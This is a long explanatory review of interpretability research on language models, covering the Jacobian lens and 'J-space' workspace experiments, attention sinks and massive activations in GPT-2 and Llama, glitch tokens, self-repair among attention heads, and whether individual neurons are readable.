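In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens returned mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail there. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. A single matrix can only approximate what the remaining layers do, and in Qwen3-8B the error grew with the distance from the last layer.

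An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that the model itself changes at about that depth. They replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. As the blend changed, the activation in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other. In layers from a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the first country and then jumped to the second. They measured this without the J-lens, so a fault in the lens cannot explain the jump, though the lens may still be missing content in the earlier layers.

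### Swapping an unspoken step in Claude Sonnet 4.5

On the question about the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider" in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. To test whether the model was using it, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts. If these amounts are m and n, the new activation is:

h + (n − m) × spider direction + (m − n) × ant direction

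Everything else in the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the answer matching the replacement the model's top answer in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the swap changes the answer directly, which could happen without a middle step if the direction for "spider" already contained a little of the direction for "8". They compared swapping the middle step with swapping the answer, starting at different layers. If the spider swap worked only because it carried some of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use it before it has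 computed the answer.

They also wanted to know whether J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each middle step, they built a separate probe without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at the same thing in different words. They split each probe into a part inside J-space, which made up only 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Over 90 questions, they then made swaps with each part:

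| What they swapped | Share of answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside J-space | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 6% |

Most of the information about the middle step therefore lies outside J-space, but the small part inside has most of the effect on the answer. The last row suggests that the part outside affects the answer mainly by causing later layers to write the concept back into J-space.

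In arithmetic, researchers can see several steps in order. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. The number 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers. They also asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the output.

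The J-lens also confirmed the earlier finding on rhymes. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line that ended in "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. Swapping the lens direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The swap therefore also changed the word before the rhyme, which neither direction represents.

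A middle step is most useful if the model can apply it to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded 76 times, and 101 times when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. In most failures, the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may do some calculations outside J-space, or it may represent small numbers in directions that don't correspond to single tokens.

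### Removing J-space

Some of what the model does doesn't depend on J-space, even when the relevant concept appears there. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish, so it must use another representation of the language for writing.

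To see which abilities depend on J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the test would affect intermediate work more than the choice of output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding an answer in a passage. It became much worse at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets, where it scored well below an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

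On school mathematics problems, removing J-space did much less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. This is consistent with J-space holding intermediate results that the model could otherwise write down. But J-space can't hold only such results, because removing it also hurt the model's answers to trivia questions, many of which need just one fact.

### Accessible representations and a shared workspace

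Gurnee and colleagues describe J-space as a workspace, a shared place where one part of the network can leave a result for many others to use. They borrow the idea from a theory of consciousness but take no position on whether language models have experiences.

In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues separate this claim from the weaker claim that a model has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. The stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with common mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. A model could meet only the weaker claim if, for example, one group of representations were available for arithmetic and another for creative writing, with separate mechanisms and little influence on each other. A full workspace, as the theory describes it, would also connect several specialised modules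 and send each of them the same information.

Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a set is strong, because the swaps show that the model can use the same representation for several purposes. They are less sure about a stream. J-lens directions affect an impressive share of the network, but some of that influence is to be expected because the lens selects directions for their effects.

Two experiments suggest that J-space is more than a loose collection. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read appeared in the lens at a time, and new words displaced older ones. Gurnee and colleagues also identified a small group of attention heads that copy J-lens directions between positions. They told the model that a thought might have been planted in its activations, planted one, and asked what it noticed. Removing the copying heads reduced correct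 reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads from the same layers did not reduce them. Butlin and colleagues reply that the lens could miss concepts that have no single token, which would make the limit of about six look lower than it is. The scores used to select the heads are averages, so each head might copy only part of J-space.

Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He doubts some of the finer claims about its structure and does not judge the comparison with a workspace. For older models, the claim that this memory exists is easier to test than the stronger claims. The results on Llama 2 are evidence of a usable intermediate step, but they don't show whether that step belonged to a shared stream.

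### Replications on open models

Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and left open whether smaller ones have a similar workspace, a poorer one or none. They did find J-space in a model trained only to predict text, before any assistant training. GPT-2 and GPT-J never had assistant training, so this finding removes one reason to expect them to lack J-space.

The most informative replication so far is on Qwen 3.6 27B, a recent open model. Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a lens to it using 25 prompts of 128 tokens each:

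| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model names | weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind during another task | moderate success |
| Questions across languages | replicated |
| Text with typing errors | replicated |
| Two-step facts | swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step |
| Rhymes | did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | did not replicate |

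Nanda regards the core claims as replicated, but the tests of multi-step reasoning had the worst results. On the two-step facts, swapping "France" might work in Qwen simply because its direction already contains some of "Paris", a simpler explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Sonnet 4.5. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used too many pairs like France and Paris. He thinks the failures on rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes in the experiments or to a weaker model. He also notes that many models split numbers into single digits, so a lens made from their tokens has no entry for twenty-two.

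The team found that after an ambiguous line in Qwen, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean", which the original paper had not described. Given the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explained the joke, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from these tokens, it listed the health benefits of eggs. Over several prompts, the change made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. These are early results from a few hand-picked prompts, and such a push can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept.

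Others have made the lens available for smaller and older models. *JLence*, a reproduction that runs on a laptop, covers Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models from 2024 with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online viewer, includes models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. On the question about the animal that spins webs, the viewer shows "spiders" as the top entry for a Qwen model. This readout alone doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, which would take a swap to test.

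In *J-space, open models*, Elie reports exploratory measurements on six open models. An AI agent carried them out largely on its own, and Elie describes nearly all of the work as "vibe coded". In Qwen3-1.7B, the lens directions fell into early, middle and late blocks of layers, much as they had in Sonnet 4.5. A fairly small model can therefore have this layered pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show what the middle block does.

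Elie also measured how far ahead a small change to a middle layer has an effect. The effect on the next token was at most a quarter of the immediate effect. In texts of 128 tokens, the effect from the middle block of a Qwen model then seemed to level off, and at a distance of 96 tokens it was still 56% of its size at 12. In texts of 4,096 tokens, that figure was 26%, and the effect kept shrinking. Yan and colleagues similarly found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect in Qwen3-8B. Many of these pairs link a token to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few influential positions. The average effect over all later tokens may therefore suggest more long-range preparation than there is.

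### The test on GPT-2

An informal test by someone new to the field compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. It recorded how high each lens ranked the model's own next token at each layer, using 60 prompts that were not used to fit the J-lens. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one, with the remaining layer almost a tie. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the J-lens typically ranked that token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it in the top 43 throughout.

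The code seems to have been sound, since setting J to the identity matrix gave exactly the same results as the logit lens, as it should. Leaving out the first tokens of each text, which have unusual activations in GPT-2, improved the J-lens's rankings by up to a factor of 20, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

This is weak evidence about whether GPT-2 works through steps it doesn't write out, mainly because the test measured next-token recovery. On the question about the animal that spins webs, a useful reading of a middle layer would be "spider", but that would count as a mistake in such a test because the next token is "8". Even in Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens rarely gives the next token before the last few layers. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so it was hard to beat.

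The test also covered tokens up to five places ahead, where the J-lens should have an advantage, and it did worse there too. This is a better reason to doubt that the standard J-lens suits GPT-2. But the tokens came from ordinary text, and most of them would not be the result of any hidden step.

The lens in this test was fitted on 30 sequences at first and later on 150, while the original work used 1,000 prompts. The smaller sample is probably a lesser problem. According to Nanda, the original paper's checks show that ten prompts do almost as well as a thousand, and going from 30 sequences to 150 barely changed the GPT-2 result.

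*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis of what the method costs to run, suggests a more specific cause. It also found that the standard lens does worse than the logit lens at matching GPT-2 medium's next token, this time with 100 prompts. A few directions in the averaged matrix were about ten times as strong as the rest, and they favoured grammar and punctuation over meaning. The analysis corrected for this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix:

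corrected J = J + λI

The identity matrix alone gives the logit lens, so this is a blend of the two methods. At layer 12, the blend scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. The gain is small and was found on one measure in one model, but it shows that the J-lens's poor score on GPT-2 came at least partly from how the matrix weights its directions, not from a lack of information in the middle layers.

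Neither test gave GPT-2 two-step questions or changed a middle step to see whether the answer changed too. GPT-2 small may answer too few two-step questions correctly for this experiment, so GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are better candidates. A researcher could collect two-step questions that these models get right, swap the middle step, and check whether that swap takes effect at an earlier layer than swapping the answer.

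## Why can structure in a public model go unnoticed for years?

Attention heads in BERT and GPT-2 give much of their attention to tokens that carry almost no meaning. Researchers noticed this in BERT within a year of its release, but a tested explanation of how it arises in GPT-2 did not appear until 2026. In between, several teams working on other problems came across parts of the same structure and gave them different names.

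### Attention to BERT's separator token

BERT's input format puts a special separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 extracts from Wikipedia and recorded where its 144 attention heads attended. Most extracts were 128 tokens long and contained two separators. An even spread would have given the separators about 1.6% of the attention, but they received more than half of it in layers 6 to 10.

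Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to separators when its usual function doesn't apply, and that this amounts to doing nothing. Head 10 in layer 8, for example, attends from the object of a verb to the verb, but for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to a separator. They also found evidence against the idea that separators collect a summary of the text for other heads to read. If they did, heads should attend widely across the text when they process a separator, but over 90% of their attention went to the separators themselves.

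They also calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's training error. From layer 5 upwards, changing the attention to separators would make very little difference. This supports their explanation, but only for small changes. It doesn't show what would happen if the heads had no separator to attend to.

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) also examined attention in GPT-2 small, four months after the model's release, and found that it matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers. GPT-2 doesn't put separators between passages, but its first token attracts attention in a similar way. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in GPT-2 medium, the first token receives 52% of all attention on ordinary web text.

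### Outlier dimensions

The next piece came from research on word meaning. Researchers often judge how similar two words are to a model by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (|u| |v|)

One very large coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between two vectors. The vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, although only their first coordinates match.

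*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found this in BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. In GPT-2 small's final layer, randomly chosen pairs of tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, and three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. The paper calls such coordinates "rogue dimensions". Their values depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. In most of GPT-2's layers, the vectors for first tokens were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99.

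When Timkey and van Schijndel set these coordinates to zero, GPT-2's predictions hardly changed, so they concluded that the coordinates distort similarity measurements but matter little to the model's behaviour. However, they tested only the last four layers, and they zeroed each coordinate after the normalisation step, when its large value had already affected how much the step shrank the others. In the same year, Kovaleva and colleagues reported that zeroing a few outlier weights in the normalisation steps could severely damage a model.

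### Attention sinks

In 2023, an engineering problem showed how much models depend on the first tokens. While a model generates text, it stores a key and a value for every earlier token, which are the vectors that its heads compute with K and V. In a long conversation these take up a lot of memory, so an obvious saving is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama 2 13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

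| Tokens kept | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| first 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed something in the first four positions, but it hardly mattered what. Xiao and colleagues called these positions attention sinks and explained them by the formula that turns a head's scores into attention weights:

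aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it cannot attend to nothing. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of 100 other tokens a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, the first token gets 148/248 of the attention, or 60%, and each of the others gets 0.4%. Without the first token, each of the others gets 1%. The head then adds two and a half times as much of every irrelevant token to the residual stream, and this happens in many heads at once.

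Xiao and colleagues think the first tokens take this role because every later token can attend to them. To test this, they trained small models with an extra token at the start of every text. Such a model reached a perplexity of 18.01 when it kept this token and the most recent ones, and keeping more early tokens did not help. A standard model reached 18.49 with one early token and 18.05 with two.

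### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) connected the large coordinates with the sinks. When Llama 2 7B processes a short text, each layer's output contains about 40,000 values. At most four of them are enormous, the largest around 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. They appear suddenly in layer 2, always in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In later layers, these tokens receive most of the attention. In GPT-2, the massive values occur only at the first token.

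To find out whether the model needs these values, Sun and colleagues changed them in layer 2, where they first appear:

| Change to the four values | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| none | 68.95% |
| set to zero | 36.75% |
| set to their average | 68.94% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. Llama 2 therefore depends on the massive values, but they carry almost no information about the text, because the model works equally well when a constant replaces them.

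A few massive values can affect many heads because of normalisation, which divides each vector by a measure of its overall size. At these tokens, that size depends almost entirely on the massive values, so dividing by it shrinks everything else almost to zero. The later heads therefore receive nearly the same vector whatever the word is. They compute nearly the same key and value from it, so attending to one of these tokens adds an almost constant vector to the residual stream.

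Sun and colleagues then trained small models with GPT-2's design, giving each head its own trainable key and value that belonged to no token. These models predicted text as well as standard ones but never developed massive values. Massive values still appeared in models where the extra key and value were fixed at zero, and in models where each head added a constant vector to its output. So the heads seem to use the sink for more than discarding attention. This changes the 2019 interpretation, because attending to a meaningless token may provide no information about the text and still supply a constant that later layers depend on.

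### The mechanism in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out where the first token's high scores come from in the released GPT-2 small. Their account depends on a detail that the simplified formula for attention scores leaves out. Each head adds a fixed vector b to its query, so the score that position i gives to position j is:

(xᵢQ + b) · (xⱼK) / 8 = (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) / 8 + b · (xⱼK) / 8

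The last term doesn't depend on i. If it is large for some position j, the head will favour that position whichever token it is processing. In GPT-2 small, it is very large for the first position:

1. The model adds the first position's vector to the first token's vector.
2. The first feed-forward block turns this position vector into a signal with huge values in three of the 768 coordinates.
3. In later layers, K turns these values into a key that points in much the same direction as b.
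4. The last term is therefore large, and most heads attend to the first token.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from film reviews, maths problems and computer code. They measured how much attention the first token received from tokens in the second half of each text. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 3%.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
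|---|---|
| none | 56.3% |
| remove b from every head | 25.1% |
| give the first position the second position's vector | 1.7% |
| swap the two positions' signals in the first block's output | 3.5% |
| swap the two original position vectors at the same point | 55.7% |
| remove the first token's own vector | 56.1% |
| stop K from reading the three coordinates | 36.7% |
| stop K from reading three random coordinates | 56.3% |

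The two swaps show that later layers respond to the position signal after the feed-forward block has transformed it, and hardly at all to the original position vector. Which word comes first makes almost no difference.

Removing b still leaves a quarter of the attention on the first token, so something else must contribute. Sinks also form in models that have no b, no feed-forward blocks or no position vectors, so those models must produce them differently. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that, in the models they studied, one coordinate of the input to a particular feed-forward block controls whether massive values appear.

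Researchers also disagree about what sinks are for. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes one view that heads attend to the sink when no token is relevant, and another that the model stores information there to use later. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries information about the whole input. Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how GPT-2 produces a sink but leave open why training favours one.

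The heavy attention was easy to see in 2019, but explaining it took seven years, partly because each team had a different problem and stopped once it had solved that problem. Clark and colleagues measured attention but did not look for the coordinates behind it. Timkey and van Schijndel found the coordinates in GPT-2 and wanted to correct for them when comparing words. Xiao and colleagues needed a chatbot that could keep running. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, which describes itself as the first survey of the subject, appeared only in April 2026.

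### Glitch tokens

GPT-2's vocabulary contained another oddity that people could have found at any time after February 2019. In January 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping GPT-2's and GPT-J's tokens by the similarity of their vectors. They used a standard method that assigns each token to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Most groups made some sense, but the same strange tokens kept appearing near the centres. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) explains that these were the tokens nearest to the average of all 50,257 vectors.

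The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a Reddit poster's username. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins reported that prompts containing this and similar tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models fail in ways nobody had documented, including one model that reliably produced insults aimed at Watkins. Many of the tokens made a model's answers vary even on settings that should have produced the same answer every time.

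*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces the problem to developers choosing a language model's vocabulary in a separate step from training. The vocabulary can therefore include a token that hardly ever appears in the training text. The model then learns little that distinguishes this token from any other, which would explain why the token's vector stays near the average.

Benchmarks missed these tokens for the same reason. If a string almost never occurs in a huge collection of web text, it is unlikely to occur in a few thousand test questions. Even if one question in 10,000 contained a glitch token and the model got every such question wrong, its score would fall by only 0.01 percentage points. Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens because they started from the weights, where every token, however rare, has a vector.

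A glitch token is a gap in what the model learned, not a hidden process, but it shows that a fault can remain in a public file for four years without affecting any published score. Better tools have largely removed this blind spot. Land and Bartolo's method searches the vocabulary and the weights for poorly trained tokens, then checks the candidates with prompts.

### Self-repair

Even when researchers are studying the right behaviour, ablation can miss a component because other components compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues
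called this self-repair the Hydra effect in 2023. The best-known example is the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these backup heads hide. On the paper's prompts, removing the three main name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name only from 2.57 logits to 2.29. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

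Self-repair therefore makes both sets of heads look unimportant, the main heads because others compensate for them and the backups because the main heads are still working. Gong and colleagues proved that if a backup has no effect at all in the intact model, its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it may be the same as those of an irrelevant component. In that case, no scoring formula based only on those measurements could tell the two apart.

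Their solution is to measure each head's effect twice:

score = effect of removing the head once the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

A backup should score highly because its effect grows after the main heads fail. Gong and colleagues calculated how often each method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 60% for ordinary ablation, 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model, and 94% for the new score. The new score's figure fell to 40% when they instead removed three other heads whose loss did similar damage, so the result isn't just a general response to damage.

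They also checked that the heads they had found do the repairing. After removing the main name movers, they held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not compensate. The preference for the right name fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

The backups were already partly active before the removal. Together they added 0.57 to the right name's lead, and this contribution rose to 1.68 afterward. This fits Ahmad and colleagues' argument that such heads adjust gradually rather than switching on only after a failure. Their earlier activity also makes them easier to find than the completely inactive backup in the proof.

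The new method removes much of this blind spot when researchers already know the main components, but it is less certain to do so elsewhere. In tests on other groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the score usually agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Heads that matter only in combination

Backups are one case of a more general problem. Suppose that a behaviour depends on two heads. Whether a researcher notices them depends on how the heads combine and on which test the researcher uses:

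| How the heads combine | Removing one from the intact model | Restoring one after removing both |
|---|---|---|
| either is enough | no effect | behaviour returns |
| both are needed | behaviour fails | no effect |

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations among ten heads from GPT-2 small's name circuit. They ran the model with each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten in place, replacing the missing heads with their average outputs. They compared each head's effect when it was the only one of the ten present with its effect alongside every combination of the other nine.

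| Head | Role | Effect on its own | Largest effect in combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.24 | +0.78 |
| 9.9 | name mover | −0.05 | +0.53 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | −0.02 | +0.44 |

Each number is the change, in logits, in the correct name's lead over the wrong one. These heads look useless or slightly harmful when restored alone, but each can help considerably when the right other heads are present. The known circuit suggests why. A name mover may copy the wrong name without the S-inhibition heads, and the information that head 4.11 writes helps only if an induction head reads it.

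The interactions between pairs of heads also fit the circuit. Induction and S-inhibition heads strengthened each other's effects, as two steps in a chain should. The duplicate-token head and the induction head could partly replace each other, as expected of two routes that carry the same signal.

The last column is probably slightly inflated, because it reports the best of 512 combinations and chance variation will raise the highest result. Wang and colleagues found all three heads in 2022 by tracing effects back from the output, but the experiment shows which heads a one-at-a-time search could miss in an unmapped circuit.

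Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible. GPT-2 small's 144 heads make this many pairs:

144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296

With 100 prompts for each pair of heads, a full search takes about a million runs, which is practical for such a small model. But there are 487,344 groups of three heads, over 17 million groups of four, and about 679 million pairs among the model's 36,864 MLP neurons. Searching more combinations also produces more false leads. In pure noise, the rule of two standard deviations would pick out six or seven single heads, but about 470 pairs of heads.

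Faster computers and gradient-based estimates let researchers search more pairs, and Gong and colleagues' method avoids listing every combination once the main heads are known. But none of these makes it possible to check all the larger groups. A systematic search could still miss a mechanism that needs five or six particular heads at once, unless part of it has a visible effect on its own.

### Behaviours that nobody tests

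These counts are all for a single behaviour. Testing every pair of heads on sentences about two names reveals little about how the same pairs handle dates, rhymes or computer code. A researcher would have to repeat the search for each behaviour, and there is no complete list of behaviours.

A standard test can miss a structure because it doesn't create the condition that would reveal it. Benchmarks normally give a model the whole text, including the beginning, so the attention sink is always available. The failure appeared only when engineers deleted the first tokens to save memory. Rumbelow and Watkins likewise noticed broken tokens while working on something else.

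Assumptions about where to look can also hold research back. For example, many researchers dismissed single neurons as unreadable. In 2024, Sun and colleagues observed that most studies of large language models still focused on external behaviour, such as test scores and responses to prompts.

Some tools reduce the need to guess a behaviour in advance. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), for example, studies how GPT-2's first attention layer combines pieces of words by analysing the weights, without running the model on any text. Sparse autoencoders can also reveal features that nobody was looking for, and AI agents can try far more prompts than a human team. But someone still has to decide which results are worth testing causally, and no finite set of prompts can rule out a mechanism that responds only to inputs outside that set.

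### Access and researchers' attention

Better analysis cannot overcome the obstacle of closed weights. Rumbelow and Watkins could find suspicious tokens for GPT-3 only because it shares its vocabulary with GPT-2, whose weights are public. They could test the tokens in GPT-3 and see its output, but they couldn't trace what happened inside. ChatGPT also showed the odd behaviour until OpenAI apparently patched it, within nine days of their first post. A company can also withdraw an old model. In January 2024, according to LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page, Watkins published a post subtitled "The final days of open GPT-3 research". Anyone can still download GPT-2, which is why Ran-Milo and colleagues could experiment on weights that were seven years old.

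A model's weights can be public without anyone studying them. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* studies GPT-2 partly because so many earlier interpretability papers had used it. Reusing the same models concentrates research on a few of them, so a structure in a less popular model may stay unexplained because nobody has looked.

Researchers also tend to move on to newer models. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia, but left out GPT-2, partly because their method requires a way of representing position that GPT-2 doesn't use. Sun and colleagues included GPT-2 in their survey but ran their main experiments on Llama 2. The account of the sink in GPT-2 came more than two years later.

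Developers may care less about explaining an odd structure than about whether the model works. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a new model in which many heads attended heavily to the first token. The developers added a learned sink to receive this attention instead, but several heads still attended heavily to the first token. They left the sink out of the final design because it complicated the model without fully solving the problem.

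## Were individual neurons readable all along?

For several years, most interpretability researchers believed that individual neurons in language models were too muddled to read. In October and November 2026, three studies of recent models reported that most neurons have one main role or add one concept at a time. If the same is true of GPT-2, its neurons have been readable since 2019, and people didn't try to read them because of a mistaken assumption. Otherwise, neurons may just be easier to read in recent models. The evidence doesn't settle this yet, because the early and recent studies used different models and addressed different questions.

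### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons with one clear meaning seemed rare in large language models, and offered superposition as an explanation.

Four neurons form six pairs, so a layer with four neurons can represent six features by activating a different pair for each. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so someone who studies one neuron will see it respond to three unrelated features. Later layers can still identify the feature by checking both neurons in its pair. The scheme fails when two features occur together. If all four neurons are active, for example, three different combinations of features could be the cause. Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely present at the same time.

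Under this hypothesis, the mixture of features in any one neuron is close to arbitrary, so describing neurons one by one would reveal little. This was the main argument for training sparse autoencoders to separate the features before describing them.

A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues showed this with an imaginary model that has a single on-off neuron. The text is in one of four equally likely situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. The loss, a penalty for giving the right token a low probability, depends on when the neuron is on:

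on for A only: loss = ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

on for A and B: loss = ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training favours the mixed neuron because it lowers the loss, even though a single neuron has nothing to overlap with. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives other ways this can happen. For example, a layer with two neurons and only two features might represent the features in directions halfway between the neurons, so each neuron responds to both.

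### The scores of 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, 2023). GPT-4 read the texts that activated a neuron most and wrote a short description. It then predicted, from the description alone, how active the neuron would be at each token of ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The neuron's score was the correlation between its predicted and real activations.

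More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Nick Cammarata, who had the idea for the project, later wrote that it found about 1.7% of neurons (roughly 5,200) interpretable by its most generous measure.

Bricken and colleagues got a similar result from their one-layer model. On their rubric for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. They also used a language model to predict, from a description of each neuron, which tokens that neuron would make more likely. The predictions were right 58% of the time, compared with 74% for autoencoder features and 50% for guessing.

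Even the best descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active for 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the text that activated them fitted the description. The neuron described as "days of the week", for example, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday".

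Huang and colleagues explained how such descriptions could score so well. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to both "2000" and "2001". Five random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake will probably go unnoticed.

They also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons as described. In a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value from a prompt about another year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that any of the neurons worked this way. But one neuron among 307,200 may have too little influence to change an answer, even if its description is right.

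The low scores don't show that the neurons were unreadable. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and OpenAI noted that better models wrote better ones. The descriptions also covered only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or keep count of sentences, and a description of what activates it can't distinguish the two.

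### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that determine whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or plural verb. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model has to prefer "does" to "do" to agree with "athlete", even though "managers" is closer to the verb.

Arora and colleagues made two changes to the usual method. They examined each neuron's activation, whereas earlier comparisons with autoencoders had examined the output of the feed-forward block, which sums the contributions of thousands of neurons. With this change, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect more accurately, using a method that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass.

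About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and a circuit of about 200 behaved almost exactly like the full model. These circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that link a city to its state, and they could change the answer by altering those neurons.

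However, the neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. A neuron that helps select a verb might do something quite different in many other texts, and this experiment would not detect that.

### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream. They used the Jacobian lens to find which tokens each neuron's output vector makes more likely.

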